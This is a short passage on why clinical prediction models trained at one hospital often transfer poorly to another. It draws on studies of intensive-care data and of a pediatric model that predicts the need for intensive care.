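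*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* also found, using intensive-care data from MIMIC and a European university hospital, that external data helped only when local data was scarce. Logistic regression and other simple models transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks. The random forest coped best in the sepsis study, but the patients there came from one collection and differed mainly in blood pressure, so flexibility helped the forest learn a curve that held in both groups. A flexible model trained at one hospital can also learn that hospital's ways of measuring and recording data, which do not transfer to another.

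Some outcomes require local data from the start. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models trained on data from many institutions did much worse at a single new hospital, while models trained at that hospital with the same inputs and methods did very well. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local rules, which vital signs and laboratory results don't show.
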